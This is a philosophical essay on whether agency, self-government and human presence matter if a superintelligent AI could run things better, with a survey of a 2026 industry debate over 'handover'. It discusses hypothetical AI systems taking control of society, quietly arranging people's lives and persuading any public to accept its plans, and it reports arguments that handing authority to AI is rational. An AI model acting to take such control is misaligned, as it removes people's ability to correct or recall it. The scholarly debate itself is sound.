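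Thomas Hurka, in *Games and the Good* (2006), compares achievement to knowledge. When someone knows a thing, her mind fits the world, and not by luck, while when she achieves something, the world comes to fit her aim because she understood how to bring that about. Hurka thinks an achievement is worth more when it takes a complicated plan whose parts depend on one another. On this view, reaching another star through a thousand connected decisions would be worth more than reaching it by pressing a button.

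Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes its product, and a process as difficult if it demands enough intense effort. If a pianist plays a very hard piece with ease, Hurka can call the performance an achievement because it is complex, while Bradford would have to appeal to something else, such as the years of practice behind it.

Hurka's and Bradford's accounts of achievement also suggest different kinds of help from an AI. On Hurka's account, a navigation system that let a crew plan a far more intricate voyage could add to their achievement. On Bradford's, a system that made the voyage easier would reduce the achievement unless the crew went on to attempt something harder. Achievement is one good among others on either account, so neither implies that an AI should hide a cure for cancer so that a human researcher can have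 the satisfaction of finding it. Effort in a game seems to keep its worth even when a machine could do the same thing in a moment, but whether this is true of other effort is a further question.

### Having the last word and living by one's values

David Enoch (2022), in *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics*, starts from the common assumption that, other things being equal, a life is better if the values and choices of the person living it have largely shaped it. He distinguishes two concerns within autonomy, and the distinction matters for AI. Sovereignty is having the last word over one's life, and non-alienation is living in line with one's own deep commitments. They usually go together because people usually choose by what they care about. But a man who values his health above almost everything and still smokes has the last word while acting against his values.

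An AI could give someone a life that fits her values while denying her the last word over it. Suppose it knows that a woman cares most about teaching, music and the marsh near her childhood home. It assigns her a post at a village school, moves her to a house beside the marsh and reserves her a place in the local orchestra. She would have chosen exactly this, and nothing in her life is alien to her, but the AI would not have let her choose anything else.

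The AI could defend itself by saying that she would have agreed. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, and many doubt that it can justify anything, since a person who would have agreed has not agreed. Enoch, in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, replies that it can matter, depending on which concern is at stake. Her hypothetical consent is good evidence that the arrangement fits her commitments, but it cannot give her the last word, because nobody asked her.

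The woman may be deeply committed to deciding for herself. If she is, a life without sovereignty is alien to her, however well the rest of it suits her. An AI could therefore give people a completely non-alienated life without sovereignty only if they did not care much about deciding for themselves. Its task would be easier if fewer people cared, and it could probably raise people not to care over a few generations.

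### Yudkowsky on help from a superintelligence

Yudkowsky considered these questions with superintelligence in mind, in a series of essays about what would make a future worth living in. *Living By Your Own Strength* (2008) contrasts hunter-gatherers, who strung their own bows and wove their own baskets, with modern people, who depend on tools they do not understand and could not make. Specialisation made civilisation possible, but Yudkowsky argues that it need not keep increasing for ever. A civilisation with ample power could let people take new abilities into themselves instead of relying on more and more things they understand less and less.

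Readers objected that hunter-gatherers also divided their labour, and that someone who buys a good tool has more time for what she wants to learn. The second objection is strong, because most people do not feel diminished by being unable to make a flute, and a flautist who had to carve her own might never learn to play it well. The essay's complaint is more convincing when applied to abilities that are central to a person's life.

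The second essay, *Free to Optimize* (Yudkowsky, 2009), is about the outcomes of people's choices. It distinguishes two ways help from a stronger agent can go wrong. People may trust the help so completely that they stop trying, like some heirs to large trust funds. Or the help may be so thorough that it cuts the link between what they choose and what happens to them. An AI could perhaps fix the first problem by pretending that it would not step in, but Yudkowsky rejects this, arguing that people can want to steer their lives, not just to believe that they do.

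The second problem is harder to pin down, and Yudkowsky illustrates it with an example. An AI wants a man to end up with at least $1,000,000. It predicts that he will earn $999,750 if left alone, so it gives him $250. The AI would have given him the whole million if it had predicted that he would earn nothing, though here it seems to have contributed almost nothing. A different AI gives him $1,000,000 regardless of what he is going to do, and he earns his $999,750 on top.

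If *e* is what the man earns by his own work, and *e* is below a million, the two policies leave him with these totals:

- Topping up: *e* + (1,000,000 − *e*) = $1,000,000
- Flat gift: *e* + 1,000,000

Under the first policy, his total does not depend on *e*. Under the second, every extra dollar he earns makes him a dollar richer. The second AI has interfered less with his control over how things turn out, even though it has given him 4,000 times as much money. On this view, what matters is how the AI would have responded to his other choices, which can't be inferred from the size of the gift.

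One could object that after the first AI hands over $250 and leaves, the man would have only $250 if he then stopped working. Yudkowsky answers that the AI would have foreseen this and given him more at the start. Whether the AI has interfered therefore depends partly on how it reached its decision, and Yudkowsky admits that this is an odd thing for a preference to depend on. He accepts it because people sometimes care about how a result comes about as well as the result itself. They do not always, and he says he would not care who cured cancer so long as somebody did. The sick child and the novel differ in the same way, and the difference seems to depend on whether having a part in the result is one of the things the person wanted.

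Yudkowsky tentatively proposes that the AI improve the rules of the world and otherwise leave people alone. Courts follow precedent partly so that people can predict the law and plan around it. Similarly, people know that gravity has no exceptions, so they don't pray for it to spare their aeroplanes, and engineers learn to use it. A reader of the essay worried that any rules worth having might be too complicated to work like gravity. For instance, the AI would have to make constant judgments to apply a rule that no child ever dies in an accident, so it would again be meddling in people's lives.

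A simpler rule might be enough for space settlement. The AI could announce in advance that it will always evacuate settlers whose lives are in danger but will never rescue a failing town. The town's survival would then depend on the settlers' decisions, but their own survival would not.

### Does welfare already include agency?

A welfarist can accept nearly everything so far and deny that it counts against welfarism. If people want to run their own lives, or if running one's own life is itself good for a person, then someone who loses agency loses welfare. On this view, the AI should include that loss in its calculation, which then accounts for everything of value. This could be called the absorption objection. Its strength depends on the theory of welfare behind it.

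Hedonists count only the pleasure that people take in acting, so they deny that agency has any value of its own and explain why it seems to. In *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006), Roger Crisp accepts that a person who writes a great novel and a person who has the same experiences in a machine have equally good lives. On his account, people came to admire accomplishment because groups did better when they praised members who got useful things done.

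The explanation is plausible, though it faces the same difficulty as other evolutionary debunking arguments. The disagreement between hedonists and defenders of agency also affects what an AI should build. An AI acting on Crisp's view should want people to believe that their decisions matter, but would have no reason to make the belief true if a convincing illusion, such as the control room whose levers connect to nothing, were easier to create and equally pleasant. Nozick describes a man whose friends only pretend to admire his work and whose children secretly detest him, and observes that few parents would want such a life for their child, however happy it felt.

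A desire theorist can treat the value of agency as part of well-being as long as people want agency. On this view, a traveller who wants to choose her own route is worse off if the AI chooses it and lets her think she did, because what she wanted has not happened. A desire theorist and a pluralist may disagree only about how to classify this loss.

The view that acting for oneself is good in itself differs from desire theories when people have no desire to act for themselves. Suppose people who grew up in the AI's care have never wanted to decide anything important. On a simple desire theory, they lose nothing by not deciding, and an AI that raised them to feel that way would have prevented a loss, not caused one. A theory based on what people would want if fully informed does better, since some of them would then want to decide, but others might learn all about self-direction and still not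 care for it. Nozick held that a real connection to the world matters whether or not people desire it, and that they desire it because it matters. Sen similarly notes that it is natural to say one desires something because one values it, but strange to say the reverse. If they are right, an AI that removed people's desire to decide for themselves would still leave them without something valuable.

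Counting all of a person's desires towards her welfare also creates a problem in cases like the volunteer's. If she most wanted to be at the shelter, then she was better off there, even if she was tired. Mark Overvold pointed out in 1980 that theories of this kind make genuine self-sacrifice impossible, since whatever a well-informed person most wants to do is best for her. Parfit's Success Theory avoids this problem, but it places her success in getting strangers housed outside her welfare, which brings back Sen's distinction between agency and well-being.

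On an objective-list theory, the dispute is often only verbal. Suppose one philosopher says that choosing her own route makes a traveller's life better for her, while another says that it makes the outcome better without benefiting her. If both give that choice the same weight, they will rank the crewed plan and the probe plan in the same order. The main danger is that an AI might count agency twice. Suppose the crewed plan provides 60 units of enjoyment and 30 of agency, while the probe plan provides 100 and 5. The probe plan scores higher, 105 to 90. If the AI includes agency in welfare and then adds it again as a separate value, the crewed plan wrongly comes out ahead, 120 to 110.

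Some differences remain even here, because welfare belongs to someone. Suppose a contented passenger has no say in anything on the ship. If agency is part of her welfare, she is badly off in one respect, and an AI that gives priority to the worst off has a reason to help her before others. If agency is valuable but not part of her welfare, her lack of a say makes the ship a worse place, but she may be doing as well as anyone aboard and have no special claim to help.

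Defining welfare to include agency does not ensure that an AI will measure agency. If its designers tell it to promote welfare but judge its success by how satisfied people say they are, a contented person who lets the AI act for them will score very well.

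## The view that humanity should govern its own future

A people can lose control of its collective future while each of its members still chooses their own work and friends. Philosophers argued about whether this matters long before anyone worried about superintelligence, because kings and colonial governments also claimed to rule people for their own good. Defenders of self-government think a people should decide its own future even when someone else would decide better. They give several reasons, some of which don't apply if the ruler is an aligned AI.

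### Mill's good despot

In chapter 3 of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill attacks a common saying of his day, that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if people could be sure of a good despot. He first raises a practical difficulty, that the despot would need accurate and detailed information about every branch of government in every district, and enough time to attend to it all. Even if a ruler could manage this, he argues, the result would be one man of "superhuman mental activity managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people".

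That is close to a description of handover, and Mill objects to what such an arrangement would do to the people. He argues that hardly anyone thinks hard about a question unless the answer might be of practical use. People who could not affect public decisions would stop thinking about them and care only about their families and private business. They would put up with bad policies as things beyond their control.

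Mill also considers a despot who allows a free press. Eventually most of the public will oppose one of his policies. If he gives way, he becomes a constitutional monarch. If he does not, he must either suppress the opposition or quarrel with the nation indefinitely. A superintelligence that let people debate its plans for space would face the same choice, except that it might be able to persuade almost any public. People could then debate freely, but the superintelligence would nearly always win.

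Most of this argument is instrumental. Mill cares about how passive obedience affects people's minds and characters, and an AI could look for other ways to exercise them, such as letting towns run their own affairs while it handled everything larger. Mill praised jury service and parish office as training in public spirit. Such duties probably train people only when something depends on them, so a council whose mistakes the AI quietly repaired would teach its members little. This is a reason to leave people some real decisions, but those need not include where humanity goes in the next thousand years.

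Mill also made an exception for peoples he called barbarians. He thought it legitimate to rule them by despotism if the aim was to improve them. He had spent his career at the East India Company, which ruled much of India. An AI might see all of humanity the way British officials saw Indians.

Opponents of colonial rule often made a claim that sounds stronger than Mill's. Manuel Quezon, who became president of the Philippines in 1935, while the country was still under American rule, said he would rather have a government run like hell by Filipinos than one run like heaven by Americans. This makes self-government sound like a terminal value, but Quezon added that Filipinos could always change a bad government of their own. That is an instrumental reason, and it would be a weak one if the foreign rulers were certain to keep governing well.

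### The kind master

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) offers a reason for self-government that does not depend on how well the ruler behaves. Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, and says that one person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices at will, whether or not he ever does. A slave with a kind master may go where he likes all his life, but only because the master lets him, and he may have to watch the master's moods. Pettit thinks the familiar view that people are free as long as nobody interferes with their choices cannot explain what is wrong with this kind of slavery. On his account, a law can restrict people without dominating them, provided that they control those who make it.

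An AI with unlimited power over humanity looks like a kind master on a larger scale. A harder case is an AI that people chose in a fair vote and cannot remove. Pettit denies that consent is enough, since someone who freely signs a contract of slavery is still a slave. He thinks people need a lasting ability to challenge the power over them. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he imagines someone who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells her to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If she refuses him the key tonight, she interferes with him but does not dominate him, because he can end the arrangement tomorrow. If he had told her never to return it, whatever he might say later, she would have power over him that he could not take back.

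On Pettit's account, the vote therefore matters much less than people's ability to recall the AI. It matters least to people born afterwards, who had no part in it. An AI that people could dismiss at a year's notice might run almost everything without dominating anyone, provided the dismissal would work.

A defender of handover can object that a master may suddenly turn cruel, while an aligned AI would not. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two critics of Pettit, hold that a person's freedom depends on how probable interference is. On this view, a master who will almost certainly never interfere takes away little of a slave's freedom, and a reliably benevolent AI would take away little of ours. Pettit replies that a slave could then make himself free by flattering his master until interference became unlikely, which seems absurd. This reply works against human masters but is less persuasive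 against an AI that nobody needs to flatter or fear, because the only complaint left is that people depend on a will that is not their own. Some readers will find that complaint decisive, while others will see nothing wrong with dependence that is perfectly safe.

Pettit's account may also count too much as domination. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), Thomas Simpson points out that any large enough group of citizens could overpower one of their neighbours if they chose to. If the ability to interfere is enough for domination, everybody is always dominated. Such a group would first have to form and agree on a plan, whereas a superintelligence could act at once. But this difference only makes interference by the group less likely, and Pettit denies that domination depends on how likely interference is.

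### Does only the result count?

Richard Arneson argues in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004) that democracy is justified only by its results. In his view, a vote is a small share of power over other people, and nobody has a basic right to such power. Parents may make decisions for a child because this serves the child, and voters may make decisions for one another only if this produces better results over time than any feasible alternative. Arneson counts respect for people's moral rights among these results, so he is not necessarily a welfarist.

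Niko Kolodny disagrees in *Rule Over None* (2014). He accepts that one vote in a large electorate has almost no influence, so he bases the value of democracy on how citizens relate to one another. He argues that if some people had more say than others over decisions that bind everyone, the rest would be their social inferiors. An equal opportunity to influence those decisions is therefore part of living as equals, rather than a means to it.

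Suppose an AI has ruled for two hundred years without a war, a famine or a wrongful conviction. If there is good reason to expect this to continue, Arneson should regard its rule as legitimate. People campaigning for elections would be asking for power even though others would be wrongly convicted as a result.

One would expect Kolodny's argument to condemn the AI, but it may not. All humans have the same say under its rule, namely none, so no human outranks another. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Kolodny describes the complaint as one about being set beneath another natural person. An AI may not be a person in that sense, and an impartial one might even leave people more equal than elections do, since wealthy donors have more influence than other voters. (If a company's engineers controlled the AI, they would be everyone's superiors, and Kolodny's argument would apply in full.)

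A defender of the argument against AI rule could say that people can be inferior to an AI after all. A drought also restricts people's lives, but a ruling AI, unlike a drought, could understand a petition and turn it down. The defender could instead appeal to a different value. Anna Stilz, in *Territorial Sovereignty* (2019), defends self-determination by arguing that people have an interest in jointly authoring their political institutions. This explains Quezon's remark better than equality does, because a foreign governor who treated all Filipinos alike would still have made their laws for them. That interest would count against an AI that had imposed itself, but less clearly against one that people had designed together and still endorsed.

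In a second, clearer case, two planets have equally capable AIs and identical results. On one the AI issues decrees, while on the other it advises an elected assembly, which has always taken its advice. Arneson has no reason to prefer either planet, as long as both can expect the same results in future. Anyone who values self-government for its own sake should prefer the planet with the assembly, because the assembly could have refused the advice and the AI would have obeyed. Yudkowsky's example of the topped-up income also depends on how the AI would have responded to other choices.

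This preference is harder to defend once the assembly does refuse the AI's advice. If the assembly builds a dam against the AI's warning and two hundred people drown, a defender of self-government need not approve of the decision, but he must either accept that the assembly was entitled to make it or say at what point it would have lost that right. David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) supports him on one point, arguing that it is a fallacy to infer that someone should be in charge from the fact that he knows best. The AI was correct about the dam, but that alone did not entitle it to overrule the assembly.

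### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) seems to offer a way around the conflict between good results and self-government. He proposed that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. He starts with a person who must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. She decides to take box A because she guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B, so in another sense she wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this second kind of wanting her volition.

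The AI would extend this to everyone and to much harder questions. It would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would also track how uncertain its predictions were and how much the resulting wishes contradicted one another, and would act only where people's wishes largely agreed. Yudkowsky wanted objections to count for more than approval, so that stopping the AI from doing something would be easier than getting it done. The AI would end malaria if nearly everyone would want that on reflection, but it would leave religion alone if people would still disagree about it after long thought.

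Yudkowsky's stated aims include keeping humankind ultimately in charge of its own destiny, and he acknowledged that the process might replace itself with something quite different. But nobody votes at any stage, and the AI acts on its own prediction of what people would say, so its authority rests on hypothetical consent. In Enoch's terms, this could give humanity a future that fits its deepest commitments without giving it the last word. The proposal also would not satisfy Pettit unless the extrapolated wishes happened to include a power of recall.

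Isaiah Berlin described the political danger of such reasoning in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). Rulers who claim to know what people's "real" selves want can ignore what those people say. A woman who protested against the AI's plans might be told that a wiser version of her supported them, and she would have no way to check. Unlike Berlin's tyrants, who were usually wrong about this, Yudkowsky's AI would by assumption be right. Still, a protester could reasonably want her present opinion to count, even if she would later change it.

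### Growiec's argument that humanity would refuse

If people would on reflection insist on running their own affairs, an AI that carried out their extrapolated wishes would have to let them. The economist Jakub Growiec argued in early 2026 that they would insist. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People generally try to gain as much control over their surroundings as they can. They try to survive and have children, to gather resources, to use them efficiently, and to find better ways of doing all this.
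2. Conflict and poor coordination prevent these efforts from adding up to what humanity as a whole wants.
3. Humanity's extrapolated volition is what it would pursue without those obstacles. We cannot know it in full, but we can infer some of it from what people pursue now.
4. It therefore includes the greatest possible human control over the universe, with humanity subordinate to nobody.
5. A future in which AI replaces humanity or takes control away from it would conflict with that volition, even if the change were peaceful.

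Growiec also thinks the only good future with a superintelligence is one in which it pursues humanity's extrapolated volition, and that people could hand over control if they had proof that it would. This is hard to reconcile with his view above, because if that volition forbids losing control, the superintelligence could fulfil it only by leaving people in charge. It could do this in principle by guarding against disasters and otherwise following human decisions, but Growiec says he cannot imagine a concrete path to a good future under a superintelligence.

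The argument is weakest between the third and fourth steps. Growiec takes his list of what people pursue from work by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom on what almost any AI would pursue, because resources and survival help with nearly everything. He accepts that these goals are instrumental and would follow from almost any final goal, so people's pursuit of control is poor evidence that they value it for its own sake. A man can save for decades to pay for his daughter's education without caring about money itself. Extrapolation makes the problem worse because it gives people more knowledge. If they learned that an AI would reliably secure whatever they wanted control for, they would lose their instrumental reasons for keeping control.

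Wanting control for oneself is also different from wanting humanity to have it. Two farmers may each want to control the same river. A world government that divided the water would give neither farmer that control, only one vote among billions. Their wish for control does not obviously make them prefer that government to an AI that divided the water better.

Growiec could reply that people often come to value for its own sake what they first valued as a means, as Mill said of virtue, and that extrapolation should start from the values people have now, however they acquired them. This is a fair reply, but it needs evidence that people have come to value control for its own sake and would still do so after reflection. Growiec describes his belief that humanity would refuse even a peaceful loss of control as an intuition, and does not claim to have proof.

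### The dispute of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, people at the leading AI companies began to argue in public about handing control to AI. Some who object might only distrust the AI, and would drop their objection if they knew it was safe and well-meaning. Others might object even if people's lives would go better under the AI, because they value self-government for its own sake. Their public statements are usually too brief to show which objection they hold, and the speakers work for competing companies.

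In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay adapted from a lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes the prevailing belief that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people in the industry hold this belief because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He argued that they have overestimated the speed of the change. If they had known five or ten years ago what today's AI could do, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. Ball admitted that he might be wrong, and that many principles of liberalism might not survive if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete human ones.

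The employment figures bear only on whether the outcome is inevitable, which is separate from Ball's objection to it. He rejects "the forfeiture of human primacy" while reporting that researchers largely expect AI to become better than people at running companies and governments. This comes close to saying that human primacy matters for its own sake. But he also hopes that people will use AI to expand their abilities, and, like Mill, he may object to passivity mainly because of what it does to people.

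Teslo doubts that anyone could show that an AI is benevolent, but her essay is mainly about futures that their advocates consider good. In these futures, people live in comfort but no longer decide where their civilisation is going, which seems to her closer to dystopia than utopia. She asks how people would still be useful to one another, a question that matters to welfarists too. She also objects to the lack of consent and democracy, and this objection would apply even if the AI were benevolent.

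The remarks of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, are harder to classify. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that a cure for cancer in exchange for all agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch". The AI delivers the cure in this example, which suggests that he objects to more than the risk of failure. But he may have meant only that the public would dislike the offer. In September he had given the United Nations Security Council a safety reason, warning of systems whose decisions people could no longer understand or control.

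Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on November 22 that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. IANS's *'Handover of society' to AI is risky as superintelligence is arriving* (2026) also quotes his complaint that "lazy thinking" in the industry treats superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem to solve. Wang thinks much more is at stake. Beyond opposing a handover, he wants a future in which all humans have greater agency. He did not say whether agency matters for its own sake or because people with more of it live better.

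Three days later, the news site Axios published *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), which presented such remarks as a reaction to opinion inside Anthropic. According to Mills, some of the company's employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue on instrumental grounds that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control is irrational or even unethical, and they cite self-driving cars.

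Mills linked this opinion to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in February that people would want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. She also quoted his view that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. The Straits Times repeats his 2024 prediction that AI systems would be leaders who order humans around. That remark looks more alarming without its context. Mills explains that Amodei was talking about research, where a professor now supervises graduate students and an AI might one day supervise people.

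Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He compared rule by AI with autocracy, which he would reject even if it made decisions more efficiently. Of all the statements, this one comes closest to asserting a terminal value, because Amodei names what people might gain by giving up self-determination and refuses the exchange. The statement is not conclusive, since someone could also reject autocracy in every case because autocrats so often turn out badly. But together with his earlier remark about staying in charge despite worse decisions, it is difficult to read as mere distrust.

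Amodei also distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction works for those examples but less well for a possibility he raised in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, that AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward in humans. Deciding people's incomes is both a task and a large part of governing. Pettit's example of the cupboard key suggests asking instead whether people could take the job back.

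Some critics did not accept Amodei's reply. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argued that a commitment to democracy is incompatible with building machines to replace people, since nobody voted for that. If Lovely is right, Amodei's conduct conflicts with the value he asserts, though he could still hold it. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it reasonable to infer that Amodei supports handover from his own writing and from the more explicit statements of other Anthropic leaders. However, what his colleagues say is better evidence about the company than about him. A day earlier, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz had reached the opposite conclusion in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), finding the denial consistent with all of Amodei's public statements that Mowshowitz knew of.

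Mowshowitz nevertheless suspects that most AI companies have no workable alternative to handover, even though their leaders know that people do not want it. This may explain part of the disagreement, because Williams could be right about where Anthropic's work is leading even if Amodei sincerely opposes the result.

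## The view that humans should remain present in the future

A self-governing humanity could choose to end itself. Suppose that over two centuries people choose to have fewer and fewer children, and conscious artificial minds gradually replace humans. Nobody is forced into this or dies early, and the new minds are happier than people ever were. Humanity has decided its own course and total welfare has risen, but eventually no humans are left. Anyone who thinks something has gone wrong here must think it matters whether humans are present.

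In a milder version, humans survive but much greater minds overshadow them. Yudkowsky's discussion of Banks's Culture novels is about this possibility.

### The Culture and Narnia

In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, people live in perfect health for about four hundred years and can have nearly anything they ask for. Banks writes that one desire their society cannot satisfy from within is the urge not to feel useless, which they deal with by helping less advanced civilisations. In *Amputation of Destiny*, posted in December 2008, Yudkowsky doubts that this can justify their lives, because the Minds, the AIs that run the Culture, could do the same work faster. He adds that people whose only purpose was to rescue others would have nothing to live for once nobody needed rescuing.

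Yudkowsky compares the Culture with Narnia. In C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, four children fight the White Witch, but the great lion Aslan defeats her, and he could have led the armies without them. Yudkowsky thinks the plot would make more sense if Lewis had left Aslan out. With him there, the children aren't needed, and the Minds put the Culture's human citizens in the same position. Yudkowsky thinks a Mind would take over the role of main character even if it never interfered with anyone. He therefore rejects an imaginary reader's objection that the real trouble is the way the Minds meddle with people, which good laws could prevent.

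He then makes his question about a world without Minds more concrete by asking whether people who already had health, long life and the prospect of further growth would want someone to create new superintelligences near them, or would rather stay the main characters themselves. He thinks the answer would not settle the matter but would be highly informative, because people have only their own preferences to build a future from.

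Some of Yudkowsky's readers did not share his preference. One would welcome the Minds for the sake of diversity, and pointed out that he was never going to be the main character. Nearly everyone already lives in a world whose course others mostly determine, and they may not care much whether those others are human. Another commenter complained that Yudkowsky was only listing his own wishes, which probably differ from most people's. Yudkowsky replied that it is unclear what could count as an argument for a terminal value, beyond sharing the mental images that bring out the preference. This is a reasonable reply, but it gives readers no reason to change their minds if those images don't move them.

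Yudkowsky wants temporary priority for the humans already alive. Once they have grown into Minds, at whatever pace makes for a good life, he would have them decide what sort of galaxy to create and who should live in it. New people might be Minds from the start, or might by temperament not mind being overshadowed. He imagines a critic who accuses him of caring too much about six billion people out of all of space and time. He answers that he wants concern for the living to continue in the future, so the future should begin with it.

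### A superintelligence that feels nothing

Yudkowsky therefore proposes that the first superintelligence should not be sentient, if its designers can manage this and can be sure that they have. He considers creating a new kind of sentient mind a huge, irreversible step, and he refuses to take it on his own authority. He also worries that an AI that predicts people by simulating them in detail might create conscious people inside its own calculations. To prevent this, designers would need a test that could certify some computations as definitely not persons. Yudkowsky thinks it is probably easier to build one powerful system without experiences than to find such a test, though he admits he is still somewhat confused about the subject.

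A machine that feels nothing has no life story, so it cannot be the main character in the way Aslan is, but it could still make human effort unnecessary. A ship's crew has little to do if the autopilot can run the ship without them, whether or not it has feelings. The proposal does more to keep choices open than to preserve a role for human effort. As long as there are no new sentient minds, no one else's interests compete with human interests, and people can decide later whether to create such minds. Yudkowsky connects this with coherent extrapolated volition, which also leaves unsettled moral questions open.

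The first commenter on the essay sees a problem with the idea that humans should grow into Minds. Out of six billion people, at least one will want to become a Mind immediately. If the AI lets him, this former neighbour can make everyone else's efforts superfluous. If the AI refuses, it is restricting one person's intelligence because others aren't ready for anyone that clever, which the commenter calls an odd moral stance.

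Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could either fence off people who grow too fast or slow down their subjective time. Suppose one woman doubles her abilities with every year she experiences, while her brother needs two years. If the AI runs her mind at half speed, she experiences five years in a decade and he experiences ten, so both double their abilities five times and neither gets ahead. A later commenter replied that people would care a great deal about how fast their minds ran, and that society would split according to who could still talk to whom. The sister, for example, would find it hard to hold a conversation with her brother. The AI would also set the pace of everyone's life, taking away a good deal of their agency to keep humans at the centre of events.

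### Why people now need people later

Yudkowsky appeals to a preference, but other writers have tried to explain why the end of humanity would matter even if nobody suffered. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. He borrows a second case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone has become infertile but everybody now alive can live out a full life.

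Scheffler conjectures that in either case people would lose confidence in much of what they do. A researcher looking for a cancer treatment that is decades away would see little point in continuing. A historian or a novelist might feel the same, although neither had thought of the work as being for posterity. He concludes that people depend far more than they realise on the existence of later people they will never meet.

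This is a psychological claim and, as Scheffler admits, a conjecture. Harry Frankfurt, replying in the same book, thought people would go on caring about many things, such as music and friendship. Susan Wolf asked whether they would be right to lose heart, since humanity will die out eventually anyway.

Scheffler's conjecture also supports human presence less than it first seems to. In the quiet replacement, the novelist will have artificial readers after her death, who may love novels and know hers by heart. She might find them as consoling as human readers, or she might feel that her books were merely being preserved, as if in a museum. If they would console her, she needs heirs who care about what she cares about, but they need not be human. The cancer researcher is worse off, because the artificial minds have no use for his treatment.

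### Keeping what already exists

G. A. Cohen, a left-wing political philosopher, defended a form of conservatism in his essay *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011). He noticed that he didn't want his Oxford college, All Souls, to change much, even into something somewhat better. He argued that when people value a thing, they value that particular thing, not just the amount of value it contains. A museum that burned a good painting would have reason to regret it even if the fire somehow produced a slightly better one.

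Under Cohen's argument, a person could admit that the new minds replacing humanity would have better lives and still have a reason to keep humanity. But Cohen thought a good enough replacement could outweigh the reason to preserve what exists. He also made an exception for injustice, which nobody should conserve merely because it exists.

Cohen's argument has two further limits. Individual humans die anyway, so what we cherish would have to be humanity as a continuing line, with its languages and family histories. The argument also supports only keeping what already exists, so it is a reason not to let humanity die out on Earth but not a reason to take people to other stars, and it would also be a reason to keep the artificial minds once they existed.

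Johann Frick reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017). Many people believe that nobody has a duty to have a child merely because the child would be happy. If they are right, the happiness of future people doesn't explain why humanity should continue. Frick proposes instead that humanity is valuable for its own sake because of capacities such as moral understanding and the ability to create art and science. In his view, the right response to this value is to sustain humanity, which doesn't require creating as many people as possible.

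Frick can therefore explain why extinction would be bad without concluding that a trillion humans would be better than a billion. But artificial minds might share the capacities he lists. If they did, it would be hard to explain on these grounds alone why humans in particular should continue. A defender of presence could combine the two arguments, using Frick's to show that humanity is valuable and Cohen's to show that an equally valuable substitute does not make up for its loss. Even then, a few thousand people living comfortably on an island might be enough to sustain humanity.

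### Shiller's case for replacement

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, an article in the journal *Bioethics*, argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction. His argument runs as follows:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, and to leave out vices such as cruelty.
2. Where people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those generations are.
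3. Artificial people could have much better lives than humans, and could use resources more efficiently.
4. So once this is possible, humanity should let itself die out and leave its resources to them.

Suppose the land and energy that sustain one human at a welfare of 60 could instead sustain five artificial people at 95 each. Replacing the human would then raise total welfare from 60 to 475. Average welfare would also rise, so the case for replacement does not depend on preferring a larger population.

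Shiller supports the second premise by comparing it with one that most people already accept, that it is wrong to make a small gain by doing far greater harm to future generations. Burning coal for a small profit is wrong even though a different energy policy would lead to different people being born, so nobody alive in 2150 could say the coal had made them worse off. Shiller sees no principled way to accept that harming the future is wrong in such cases but deny that people should also benefit it.

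He thinks replacement would be the good and decent thing for the species to do, but he rules out force and suicide. Each generation would be smaller than the last, or would have artificial children instead of biological ones. He leaves open whether anyone has a strict duty to take part, and says a right to reproductive autonomy may entitle people to have human children.

Shiller answers three objections. The first is that human imperfections give life its depth. He replies that designers could give artificial people whatever imperfections are good for them, and that humans are unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery. The second is that people should improve themselves instead. He replies that starting from scratch is probably easier than repairing a body that nobody designed for repair, and that humans would still need farmland. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity.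 He thinks artificial minds could be far more varied, and that a token number of humans in small communities would be enough if the species itself had value. Frick's argument alone gives little reason to preserve more humans than that.

Scheffler's conjecture is a bigger problem for Shiller, because the second premise applies only if the harm to living people is comparatively small. If they would lose faith in their work on learning that theirs was one of the last human generations, the harm could be very large. Shiller answers that the last humans need not despair, since they would have the company of their artificial progeny. That depends on whether they would see these minds as their children or as strangers taking their place.

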